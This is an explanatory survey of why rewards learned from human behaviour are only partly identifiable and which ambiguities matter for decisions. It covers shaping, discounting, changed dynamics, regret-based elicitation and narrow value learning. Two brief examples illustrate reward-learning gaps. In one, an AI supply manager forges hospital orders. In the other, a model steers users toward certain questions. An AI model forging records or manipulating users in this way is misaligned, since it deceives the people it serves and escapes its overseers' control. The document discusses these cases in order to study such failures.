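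Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = α log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + α log Z(x). As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore write the comparison probabilities in terms of the language model and train it on the comparisons directly. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates a theorem from Rafailov and colleagues showing that this loses no generality, because every set of equivalent rewards contains one of the form α log(π/π₀).

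The prompt-dependent constant amounts to potential shaping in a process that ends after one step. Because of it, the comparisons don't show whether the answers to one prompt are better overall than the answers to another. This doesn't matter for a model that answers whatever prompt it receives, but it would matter for one that could steer a user towards certain questions. The result also covers only this kind of difference between rewards, so training may still exploit other errors in a learned reward.

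### Exceptions in an unchanged environment

Even with unlimited data and a correct behaviour model, some data sources are too weak to identify the best action. Noiseless comparisons of outcomes can fail in this way when an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose one action gives a reward of 2 for certain, another gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, and the process then ends. The certain reward is better, because the gamble is worth 1.5 on average. A person who never makes mistakes ranks the outcomes 3, 2, 0, but would rank them the same way if the best outcome were worth 10, which would make the gamble worth 5. A learner that settles on 10 as the value of the best outcome takes the gamble and has a regret of 0.5.

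Skalse and colleagues trace the problem to knowing the order of rewards but not their sizes. In some environments, noiseless comparisons of partial paths cannot distinguish a reward from any altered version that preserves its order and keeps zero at zero. Noisy comparisons would distinguish the two rewards in the example. With β = 1, the odds of preferring the best outcome to the certain one are about 2.7 to 1 if the best outcome is worth 3, and about 3,000 to 1 if it is worth 10.

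Asking the person to choose between the gamble and the certain reward would also separate them. Skalse has since proved that noiseless comparisons alone are enough if γ is at least 0.5 and the person compares every conceivable path, including those the environment makes impossible. The failure is real, but asking better questions can often fix it.

An exception that is harder to resolve arises from how people discount future rewards. A large body of behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better than the exponential discounting assumed so far, which gives it a weight of γᵗ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising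 has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0.

With k = 1, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every case.

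It is then unclear what it means to act well by one's own standards, so Skalse and Abate define three kinds of person. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. Skalse and Abate assume each type makes Boltzmann-style mistakes and ask what a learner could infer if it knew the person's type and how they discount. They consider only environments that always end within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights can otherwise add up to infinity.

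They prove that the learner generally cannot work out which policy would be optimal under exponential discounting. In nearly every environment of this kind, and for any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a discount rate γ. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. With k = 1, that weight is 1/2, and the problem still arises in some environments even when γ is also 1/2.

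For example, suppose a naive person with k = 1 and β = 1 can take a reward of 1.5 now or a reward of 2 at the next step. The person values the later reward at 1, so they take the immediate one about 62 per cent of the time. They would behave identically if the rewards were 0.5 now and 0 later, because the difference in value would again be 0.5.

Suppose an assistant chooses on the person's behalf with γ = 0.9. Under the first pair of rewards it should wait, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 1.5. Under the second it should take the immediate reward. If the first pair is true and the assistant acts on the second, its return, discounted at 0.9, is 0.3 lower than if it had waited. Potential shaping with a discount rate of 1/2 turns one pair into the other, and the terms it adds and subtracts cancel at 1/2 but not at 0.9.

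This result limits Skalse's reassuring conclusion even when the dynamics stay the same and the behaviour model is correct, but it requires the assistant to discount differently from the person. An assistant that copied the person's discounting would avoid the mismatch but face the reversal at the gym. It would have to decide whether to serve the person's earlier wish to buy the membership and exercise or their wish, one step later, to go home. Knowing the rewards exactly would not settle that choice, because the two wishes would still conflict.

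## The view that deployment always changes the conditions

The reassuring results apply when a machine acts in the same environment in which the learner watched the person. There, the machine may not need a reward function, because it can copy what the person does. A reward function is supposed to be useful in new conditions, where copying fails, but rewards that fit the data equally well can lead to different actions in those conditions. On this view, the ambiguity is harmless only when the machine could act well without a reward function.

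*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan et al., 2026) gives an example from driving. A machine that imitates expert drivers on a closed test track can do well on that track. City streets have different dynamics, so driving well there requires knowing what the experts were trying to achieve.

Cao and colleagues draw a similar motivation from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules depend on the policies they live under, so a model fitted to their behaviour under one policy can fail under another. For example, people may save little because the state pays generous pensions. If the state then cuts pensions, a forecaster who relies only on their past saving will be wrong, but one who knows what they want from their savings could predict the change.

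### When the environment stays the same

One reply is that a reward can also help in a fixed environment if the demonstrator makes mistakes. The Boltzmann-rational person in the drinks example makes choices with an average reward of 2.58. A machine that learns the reward from those choices brings coffee every time and gets a reward of 3.

This example doesn't quite show that the machine needs a reward. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses the best action more often than any other, so the machine could copy the person's most frequent action in each state.

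Copying a person's most frequent choice can fail under the maximum causal entropy model. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 and another leads to a choice between two rewards of 0.8. With β = 1 and no discounting, the person values the second door at 0.8 + log 2 ≈ 1.49, because the model adds a bonus for random choice, and takes it about 62 per cent of the time. A machine that copies the more frequent choice earns 0.8, while one that maximises the inferred reward takes the first door and earns 1.

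So a reward can be useful even when conditions stay the same, and its ambiguity is then harmless. This benefit depends on the assumption that the randomness in a person's decisions is a limitation and not something they enjoy. Conditions may also change in the relevant sense, because optimising a learned reward can itself lead the machine into situations that the data barely cover.

### How new dynamics free the reward

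Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned under one set of dynamics can be arbitrarily wrong under another. Suppose the learner watched the person under dynamics τ₁ and the machine acts under dynamics τ₂. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), one for each action in each state, some reward R₂ fits the person's behaviour exactly as well as the true reward R₁, but its expected value under τ₂ equals L(s, a) for every state and action where the two dynamics differ.

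The proof takes each action separately. The unknowns are the rewards R₂(s, a, s′), one for each next state, and they must satisfy two equations:

Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ τ₁(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

Σ τ₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a).

The first equation makes R₂ a successor-state redistribution of R₁, so the person's behaviour cannot distinguish the two rewards. The second sets R₂'s expected value in the new environment. Two different lists of probabilities that each add up to 1 cannot be multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a common solution.

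For example, suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal chance. Each is truly worth 1, but the learned reward for them is 11 and −9. The average is 1 either way, so the mistake doesn't affect behaviour. In the new environment, the chances are 0.4 and 0.6. The action's learned value is now 0.4 × 11 − 0.6 × 9 = −1, while its true value is still 1. If the machine is offered a safe option worth 0.5, it takes that instead and has a regret of 0.5.

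It could also make the opposite mistake. If the learner had the two rewards the other way round, the learned value would be 3, and the machine would turn down a safe option worth 2 for an action worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that if the dynamics differ in enough states between training and deployment, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained where the machine acts. Their result covers every data source computable from Q-values, including demonstrations by optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy people. Since no two real environments have exactly the same dynamics, the result would seem to rule out any guarantee for a reward learned from demonstrations.

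### How much of this depends on the worst case

The theorem proves only that a bad reward exists among those that fit. A learner with even a slight preference for small numbers would always choose 1 and 1 over 11 and −9, since both pairs fit equally well.

Such a preference can still lead to errors. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes with true rewards of 2 and 0, and the learner infers rewards of 1 and 1 because the average is the same. If the probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.9, the action is worth only 0.2, but the learner still values it at 1 and chooses it over the safe option, which is worth 0.5. Its regret is 0.3, even though the learned rewards contain no unusual values.

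The size of the shift also matters more than the theorem suggests. If the learned rewards are 1 + d and 1 − d, and the chance of the first outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − δ, the learned value is 1 − 2δd. In the example above, d is 10 and δ is 0.1. With a shift of one percentage point, the learned rewards would have to be 101 and −99 to produce the same error. The theorem allows rewards this large because it puts no limit on their size.

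If the learner knows that every reward lies between 0 and 2, d is at most 1. When the chances are 0.4 and 0.6, the learned value lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the machine correctly chooses the action over the safe option. When rewards are limited, a small change in the dynamics can cause only a small error at each step, but these errors can add up over a long task.

Other kinds of data would expose the mistake. A person choosing directly between the two outcomes would pick each about half the time, since both are worth 1. With β = 1, rewards of 11 and −9 would instead imply odds of hundreds of millions to one.

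More generally, noisy comparisons of complete paths determine everything about the reward except potential shaping and the values on unreachable steps. Shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics if the reward can depend on the next state. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against learning from demonstrations alone than against learning rewards in general.

### Rewards that ignore the next state

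The theorem also applies only when rewards depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reward can depend only on the state and action, successor-state redistribution disappears, because there are no separate rewards for each outcome. But this assumes that the person doesn't care which outcome follows, apart from what happens after it, and whether that is true depends on the task.

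The restriction also makes potential shaping dangerous. Suppose a traveller with discount factor γ = 0.9 chooses between two roads. The first leads to a town worth 1, the second leads to a town worth 0, and the roads themselves are worth 0. The traveller then prefers the first road by 0.9. A learner could explain this preference equally well by supposing that both towns are worth 0 and the first road itself is worth 0.9.

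Now someone rebuilds the junction so that each road leads to the town the other used to reach. The traveller would switch to the second road, but a machine with the learned reward stays on the first and incurs a regret of 0.9. Its reward depends only on states and actions, so the 0.9 stays attached to the first road after the dynamics change. If the reward could also depend on the next state, shaping would attach the 0.9 to arriving in the better town, and the machine would switch roads too.

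Some methods choose one of these rewards by convention. Hao and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy at a value the user chooses. Zero everywhere is a standard option, but in the example it gives both towns a value of 0 and the roads 0.45 and −0.45, so the machine takes the wrong road after the rebuilding. The convention makes the estimation problem well defined without supplying the missing information about the towns.

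Letting the reward depend only on the state would solve the traveller's problem. The two roads start in the same state, so the preference between them can come only from the towns. Cao and colleagues show when this works for maximum causal entropy agents. They call two states linked if a third state can lead to either, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. Their result requires either deterministic dynamics or, in each state, at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states.

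The assumption that reward depends only on the state is partly testable. With ten states and five actions, the observed policy must satisfy 40 equations with only ten unknowns, so most behaviour would contradict the assumption. The assumption also excludes much of what people care about. For example, such a reward cannot represent an objection to lying when the lie and the truth lead to the same result, unless the state records the lie.

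### Watching in several environments

A learner can also watch the same person, or people with the same reward, under different conditions. For the gamble with two outcomes, one more set of chances is enough. If the person's choices show that it is worth 1 both at even chances and at 0.4 and 0.6, the outcome rewards x and y satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.4x + 0.6y = 1,

and the only solution is x = y = 1. With three possible outcomes the learner would need three suitable sets of chances.

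Cao and colleagues prove that, for rewards on states and actions, two environments with different dynamics or discount rates usually identify the reward up to a constant, because comparing them separates the agent's immediate reward from the reward it expects later. For example, suppose two people face the same choice between a reward x now and a reward y one step later. The first has a discount factor of 0.95 and prefers waiting by 0.4, so x − 0.95y = −0.4. The second has a discount factor of 0.25 and prefers x now by 1, so x − 0.25y = 1. Either equation alone has many solutions, but together they give x = 1.5 and y = 2.

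They tested this in a simulated environment with ten states and five actions, starting the learning algorithm from six random points. Given one policy with γ = 0.95, the algorithm reproduced the policy almost perfectly every time but did not recover the true reward. When it was also given a second policy for γ = 0.25, its errors were about ten times smaller. Both policies were known exactly, which is never the case with real demonstrations.

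*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a reward learned from two environments fails in a third. There are two states, and the expert prefers one of them. Actions have no effect on where the expert goes next in the first environment, and almost none in the second. An expert with the opposite preference would therefore behave in nearly the same way, so the opposite of the true reward fits both sets of demonstrations almost perfectly, even though the environments formally differ enough to identify the reward. In the third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the preferred state or leave it, and a machine with the learned reward leaves more often than it stays.

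They replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how different the undetectable reward changes are in two environments. If the relevant angle θ is small, a change that is hidden in one environment is almost hidden in the other. When both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, its loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)),

where η and σ are constants of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger.

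The constants can make the guarantee very weak. For the standard entropy bonus, the bound includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe their conditions as sufficient for the worst case, so transfer may work far better than the bound implies. They ran a test on a small grid where one expert faced a north wind and another an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to new conditions.

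They also show that if the possible rewards are limited in size, a reward learned from one expert in one environment transfers approximately to others with nearly the same dynamics. This fits the calculation with the limited gamble and does not contradict Skalse and colleagues, who allow arbitrarily large rewards that depend on the next state.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches with copying. They generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. Some sets were uniformly diverse, meaning that every environment differed from the others by about the same amount. Others were arbitrarily diverse, mixing similar environments with very different ones. They gave every method 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert and measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments.

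| Method | Worst loss after uniformly diverse training | Worst loss after arbitrarily diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| One policy copied across several environments | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| Reward learned across all ten in rotation | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward learned where the learner chose to watch | 0.029 | 0.126 |

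A reward learned from an expert in one environment did worse than a policy copied from the expert, in a situation where the learned reward was supposed to do better. Watching the expert in several environments made reward learning do better than copying, by a wide margin in the uniformly diverse sets of environments. Copying remained competitive when all the environments revealed the same information about the reward.

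Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the learner sees more demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that no training environment reveals, and it shrinks only if the set of environments changes. In a second test with mazes, their method often chose mazes that nobody could solve. These mazes are informative because an expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same.

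### What a more capable AI changes

All these results concern changes in dynamics, where the states and actions stay the same but the transition probabilities differ, as when a car drives on ice. Villin and colleagues mention a robotics laboratory that varies the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, which is cheaper than paying a skilled operator for more demonstrations.

Greater capability can look like a change in the dynamics, depending partly on how finely one describes the actions. If the action is "attempt the repair", a more skilful machine might raise the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99. If the actions are individual hand movements, the dynamics stay the same and the machine has a better policy. A powerful system can also change how its surroundings respond, as a trading program does when its orders become large enough to move prices.

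The machine may also reach states that the person could not. Skalse and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible if the states each can reach are very different, because the learned reward in the new states will depend mostly on the biases of the learning algorithm. Watching the person in more environments helps only if some of those environments contain the new states. The problem is most worrying when the new states are dangerous ones that demonstrators never visit.

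New actions are a separate problem because they can lead to familiar states. Restricting a reward to states makes it easier to transfer, but the reward then doesn't depend on how the system reaches those states. Suppose an AI system that runs a hospital's supplies learns to forge orders, and the medicine arrives as usual. A reward that depends only on which supplies are present gives the delivery its normal value. A reward on states and actions could penalize the forgery, but the demonstrations contain no forged orders from which to learn the penalty.

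The learner can also be wrong about which actions the person had available. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that wrong assumptions about a person's options are catastrophic in some cases. For example, a learner that wrongly assumes a nurse could have used a faster machine might infer that the nurse preferred the slow one.

A more capable AI will probably bring new actions and newly reachable states more than small changes in familiar probabilities, so the most encouraging guarantees are of limited help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that every state has some minimum chance of being visited under any policy and that the set of actions stays fixed. The two-outcome example, used as an argument for pessimism, is limited in the same way because it also concerns changes in the chances of familiar outcomes.

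### Measuring real shifts

Experiments with simulated experts in randomly generated environments cannot measure how often real deployments come close to the worst case. A better test would use pairs of settings where machines actually learn and then work, such as a simulator and a factory floor, or two hospitals. Researchers could record how often each action leads to each result in both settings and calculate the principal angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these angles can be calculated from estimated probabilities, with an error proportional to the error in the estimates.

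The angles would show how much loss is possible. To find out how much occurs, researchers could train several standard algorithms on the same demonstrations, from different random starting points, and check whether the learned rewards recommend different actions in the new environment. The demonstrators could then judge the results to estimate how much reward was lost. The comparison should include a copied policy, given how well it did against rewards learned in a single environment.

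More demonstrations should reduce the loss from a shortage of data but not the loss from ambiguity. A wrong behaviour model can also cause a loss that persists as demonstrations are added, so a test that adds them would need simulated demonstrators who follow the assumed model exactly. For new states and actions, researchers would have to count the machine's steps that have no counterpart in the demonstrations and measure the loss on those steps separately.

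If the algorithms mostly agreed in the new environments and their losses were small, the worst case would be possible but rare for ordinary learners. If they disagreed widely, and the loss persisted even with more data and a correct behaviour model, ambiguity would be a practical obstacle to using learned rewards outside the environments where they were learned.

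## The view that only the decision-relevant part need be identified

Two rewards can fit the same data and have different best actions, even though one action is best or nearly best under both. Suppose one feasible reward gives three options the values 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.99, 1 and 0. The best option differs, so the data fail the yes-or-no test for tolerating ambiguity. But a machine that takes the first option loses at most 0.01. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use an example like this to argue that a learner should measure how much value it could lose because of the ambiguity. On this view, a difference between the remaining rewards matters only if it would change the decision, and only to the extent that the wrong decision would lose value.

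### The smallest worst-case loss

In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each piece of feedback shrinks the feasible set. A use consists of the things the learner could output, such as policies, and a loss L(r, x), which is what the person would lose if the learner output x and r were the true reward. If the machine has to act in a new environment, for example, the loss is the regret of policy x under the new dynamics. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it picks the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. That loss is

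I = min over x of [ max over feasible r of L(r, x) ].

Lazzati and Metelli call the quantity I the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. They consider the worst case because they do not assume a probability distribution over the feasible rewards.

Suppose two rewards remain feasible and a machine can choose between three options.

| Option | Value under the first reward | Value under the second reward | Worst-case regret |
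|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The best option is worth 10 under either reward, so C always falls short by 3, while A and B can each fall short by 10. The learner therefore chooses C, although neither reward ranks it first. Most existing methods pick one reward that fits and optimise it, so they would choose A or B. Tossing a coin between A and B would be worth 5 on average, less than C's 7. If C were worth only 4, the coin toss would be better.

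If the person compares A with B once, the learner can identify the right reward and eliminate the remaining regret of 3. Asking the person to rate C would not help, because its value is 7 under both rewards.

The same reasoning deals with the all-zero reward, which fits an optimal expert's demonstrations of any task. A learner that optimises this reward may do anything, whereas one that copies the expert has no regret under any feasible reward, as long as it stays in the same environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the gap between the two can be as large as the highest return the environment allows.

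The worst case depends on which rewards count as possible. If rewards can be any size, the machine's worst-case regret is unlimited whether or not it takes the earlier action, whose chances shift from even to 0.4 and 0.6. If each reward lies between 0 and 2, that action is worth at most 1.2, so a machine with a safe option worth 1.1 loses at most 0.1 by taking the safe option. Lazzati and Metelli keep every reward between 0 and 1, which makes losses finite, but anyone applying that limit to a real person has to justify it.

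Comparing regret across rewards also requires a common unit. Potential shaping doesn't affect regret, but scale does. If we multiply the second reward in the table by 10, B is worth 100 and C is worth 70, so choosing C can lose 30 while choosing B can lose only 10. An optimal person would act the same under the original and enlarged rewards, yet the learner now prefers B of the three options. When the data don't determine the scale, a limit on rewards does, because the worst case uses the largest version of each reward that the limit permits.

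### An algorithm for comparing two policies

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers one kind of use, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. The strength of the preference is the difference between the two policies' expected returns under the person's reward. The feedback can include choices between two paths or two policies, and demonstrations by someone whose expected return is within a known amount of the best possible.

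Rob-ReL searches the feasible set for the largest possible difference, M, and the smallest, m. It outputs the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and the largest possible error, (M − m)/2. Each search alternates between adjusting the reward and adjusting the penalties for contradicting the feedback. Both searches are convex problems, so neither can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most I + ε and the reported worst case is within ε of I. It requires some reward to satisfy every piece of feedback with a margin of ξ to spare. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of recorded paths needed for each policy is at most

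S A H⁵ / (ε²ξ²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps. With 12 states, three actions, five steps, and ε and ξ both at 0.1, this comes to about 1.1 billion. The formula is an upper bound, so far fewer paths may do in practice, but doubling the length of the task multiplies it by 32.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on a task of this size, a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, gets a reward of 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The learner had to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, for which the true value was 0.39. It received six pieces of feedback and knew the policies and dynamics exactly, so the experiment didn't test how well the method works with limited data.

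The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL output the midpoint, 0.2, and reported a largest possible error of 0.82. Its actual error was 0.19. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64, if it had picked one extreme and the truth had been the other. Under Alice's actual reward the difference was 0.39, so that learner's error could have been at most 0.39 + 0.62 = 1.01.

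Six pieces of feedback were not enough to determine even which policy Alice prefers. But if the learner only had to choose one for her, steering right could lead to a regret of up to 0.62 and steering left to a regret of up to 1.02, so it would steer right, which she does prefer. The feedback is more useful for making this choice than for estimating how strong her preference is.

A low reported loss can also come from a strict assumption. Suppose a commuter takes the train when a bus is available. If the learner assumes that the commuter chooses optimally, taking the train has no possible loss. If it assumes only that the choice is within 0.3 of the best, the train could be worse than the bus by up to 0.3. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a stricter assumption about the person lowers the loss one can calculate but raises the unknown loss from the assumption being false.

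### Asking questions that could change the decision

When the worst-case loss is too high, the learner can ask for more feedback. If it asks wherever the reward is most uncertain, many of the answers will not change what the machine does.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, had already used minimax regret to decide which questions to ask. Their learner starts with an upper and a lower limit on the reward for each action in each state. It asks whether a given reward is at least the midpoint between its limits, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but one can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

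They compared two ways of picking the next question. The first is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. The second is to weight each interval by how often the machine would take the relevant action in the relevant state, either under its current policy or under the rival policy that gives the current one its worst-case regret. If neither policy ever takes the action in that state, its reward there can't affect the current worst-case regret, so the learner using the second method doesn't ask about it.

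In 20 random environments with 50 unknown rewards each, the weighted method brought worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width, so the learner could prove that it had an optimal policy while much of the reward remained unknown. Asking about the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger task, which involved sharing computing resources between two servers, regret fell almost to zero although the learner had asked about only about 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of state and action.

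The answers in these tests came from a simulated user who never made mistakes. Calculating minimax regret exactly was feasible only for small problems, although an approximation was much faster and had small errors.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, use probabilities over rewards instead of a worst case. Their method keeps a set of policies that could plausibly be optimal and finds the two whose difference in return is most uncertain. It then asks the question expected to reveal most about that difference, which is

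G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σₛ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] r(s),

where f₁(s) and f₂(s) measure how often each policy visits state s. If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward drops out.

For example, a robot with time for only four steps collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Depending on those tastes, either of two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions instead of four.

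Lindner and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each learner could ask for 20 ratings of short clips.

| How the learner chose its questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To learn most about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To find the highest reward | 12.0 | 17.5 |
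| To tell the best policies apart | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The last method found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. But it took about 40 hours, while the others took two or three. In a driving simulator it did only slightly better than asking about the reward in general, and in a few of eight standard robot tasks, including one with a running robot, it did worse than asking random questions.

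*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which chooses the situations a person should demonstrate. It aims for a policy whose regret is at most ε with high probability. For each state, the method checks whether the machine's intended action could lose ε(1 − γ) or more compared with another action, and it selects demonstrations likely to settle whether it would. If ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, because a loss of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1 after discounting.

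Bajgar and colleagues offer a second method for people who want to know the reward itself, such as scientists studying what motivates mice in a maze. The two methods can request different demonstrations, because once a learner that only needs a good policy knows that one action is worse than another, it may not need to know how much worse.

Bajgar and colleagues also show how a plausible rule for choosing which demonstrations to request can fail. An earlier method requested demonstrations where the person's actions were hardest to predict. One test environment contains a jail that nobody can leave, where every action is equally bad. A Boltzmann-rational person acts at random there, so the actions stay unpredictable and the learner keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail. Bajgar and colleagues' guarantee covers people who make mistakes, but it assumes the learner knows β.

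Work on RLHF targets both the accuracy of the reward model and the quality of the resulting decisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes active learning as choosing the comparisons that most improve the reward model's accuracy, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tries to maintain the reward model's quality with fewer labels. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) is closer to the decision-based view, because it updates the reward and the policy together and measures success by regret.

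### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano informally draws a similar distinction between two readings of the idea that an AI system should learn what a person wants. An ambitious learner works out the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that it could carry on without them and even rebuild a civilisation they would approve of. A narrow learner works out what the person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone.

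The narrow learner needs to identify much less of the reward. It can fix a software bug without knowing how its user would weigh their own welfare against other people's. Many people have no consistent view on that question, and Christiano doubts that people even have a single answer about what they want in many such cases.

But he also doubted that narrow learning would be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to use that ability. A system that only helps with recognisable subgoals would seem not to offer it.

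Christiano replied that some narrow goals are useful across a very wide range of situations. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, to gain resources and to understand their own values better. A machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals and leave the ultimate questions to its users. It could also help them think through those questions by removing what they would recognise as errors. He expected narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control, though he said the relationship was not well understood.

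The reply moves some of the difficulty to the concept of control. A machine that has to keep its users in control needs a sound concept of control, and two such concepts can agree on every familiar case but differ on a new one, as Soares's rules about happy people and dolls do. Christiano accepts that the machine would have to learn such concepts robustly, but he claims it could do so without settling cases where people's own intuitions conflict.

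*What is narrow value learning?*, by Shah, defines a narrow learner by its behaviour. It acts as people want within some domain, and nobody expects it to cope with novel circumstances. Shah counts imitation as narrow learning. A commenter pointed out that Christiano doesn't, and Shah replied that the two definitions describe the same thing in different ways. A narrow learner can still outperform its supervisor, because people can often judge behaviour that they couldn't produce themselves.

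Shah ranks learners by how wide their domain is, from very narrow ones that know which food a person likes to very general ones that help with the person's life goals. When the domain includes every possible input, the result resembles ambitious value learning. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, widening the domain adds uses, and each new use can make another part of the reward relevant.

### When the use is open-ended

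The decision-based view depends on knowing how the learned reward will be used. Lazzati and Metelli say that this is "almost always the case". That is fair for the research they cite, in which a learner imitates an expert, trains on a particular task or transfers a skill to a new environment. But a general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of uses, since its users may ask it to plan a meal or to reorganise a company.

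In the example with options A, B and C, the learner could tolerate not knowing which reward was right because C was a good compromise. If C becomes unavailable, choosing A or B risks a regret of 10, and tossing a coin between them has an expected regret of 5, so the feedback that was adequate for the first choice is no longer enough. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their method, which looks for a good policy in a single environment. The reward it learns may not be the best one to use elsewhere, and they suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

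Lazzati and Metelli consider the case where the learner doesn't know exactly how the reward will be used, only that the use belongs to some set. The learner can then output a reward that minimizes the largest loss across the set. If the set includes every choice between gambles over the possible outcomes, the learner effectively needs full identification to bring that loss to zero. Any two rewards that differ by more than scale and a constant rank some gambles differently, so the learner must know everything else about the reward.

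The number of questions a learner must ask depends on what it has to identify. Suppose an assistant orders lunch from a canteen with ten dishes, and the person answers reliably. If all ten are always available, nine comparisons are enough to find the favourite. If any dish may run out, the assistant needs the full ranking, which takes up to 22 comparisons. If it must also weigh gambles, such as a queue that may be too long, it needs to know how much better one dish is than another. With the favourite at 1 and the least favourite at 0, it can narrow each of the other eight values to an interval of 0.01 with at most seven questions per dish, or 56 in all. Full identification then takes about 80 questions instead of nine, which is still feasible.

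Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, chose full identification because the policies available for allocating donor hearts change with medical practice, the patients and the supply of organs. They asked people to compare hypothetical results for the whole system, including results that no current policy could achieve. From the answers they learned how much weight each person gives to aims such as survival after a transplant, fewer deaths on the waiting list and equity. The weights can then guide the choice among whatever policies are available later.

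Learning each participant's weights took about 40 questions. Judged by the participants' combined weights, current US policy achieves 66 per cent of what would have been possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for those weights achieves 95 per cent. These percentages are calculated using the learned weights, so they can't show whether the weights are right.

The method needs little information because Zilberstein and colleagues assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a few known aims. They prove that if utilities can instead be any functions that never fall when an aim is better met, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of aims. This is true even for a single, known decision. Structure in people's preferences may therefore matter as much as knowing how the utilities will be used, and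 an open-ended assistant can't count on either, because nobody can list in advance all the aims its actions might affect.

The assistant could instead wait until a decision arises and ask then. It would need to know the use before acting but not before training, and Christiano's defence of narrow learning assumes that systems will keep questioning their users as circumstances change. In the example, on the day C runs out, the assistant would ask whether the person prefers A or B. This works when the person has time to answer and understands the options. It works less well when the assistant makes thousands of decisions an hour or when the user can't judge the consequences of its plans. It also doesn't help with outcomes that neither of them thought to consider.

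## The view that wrong models of human behaviour are the larger problem

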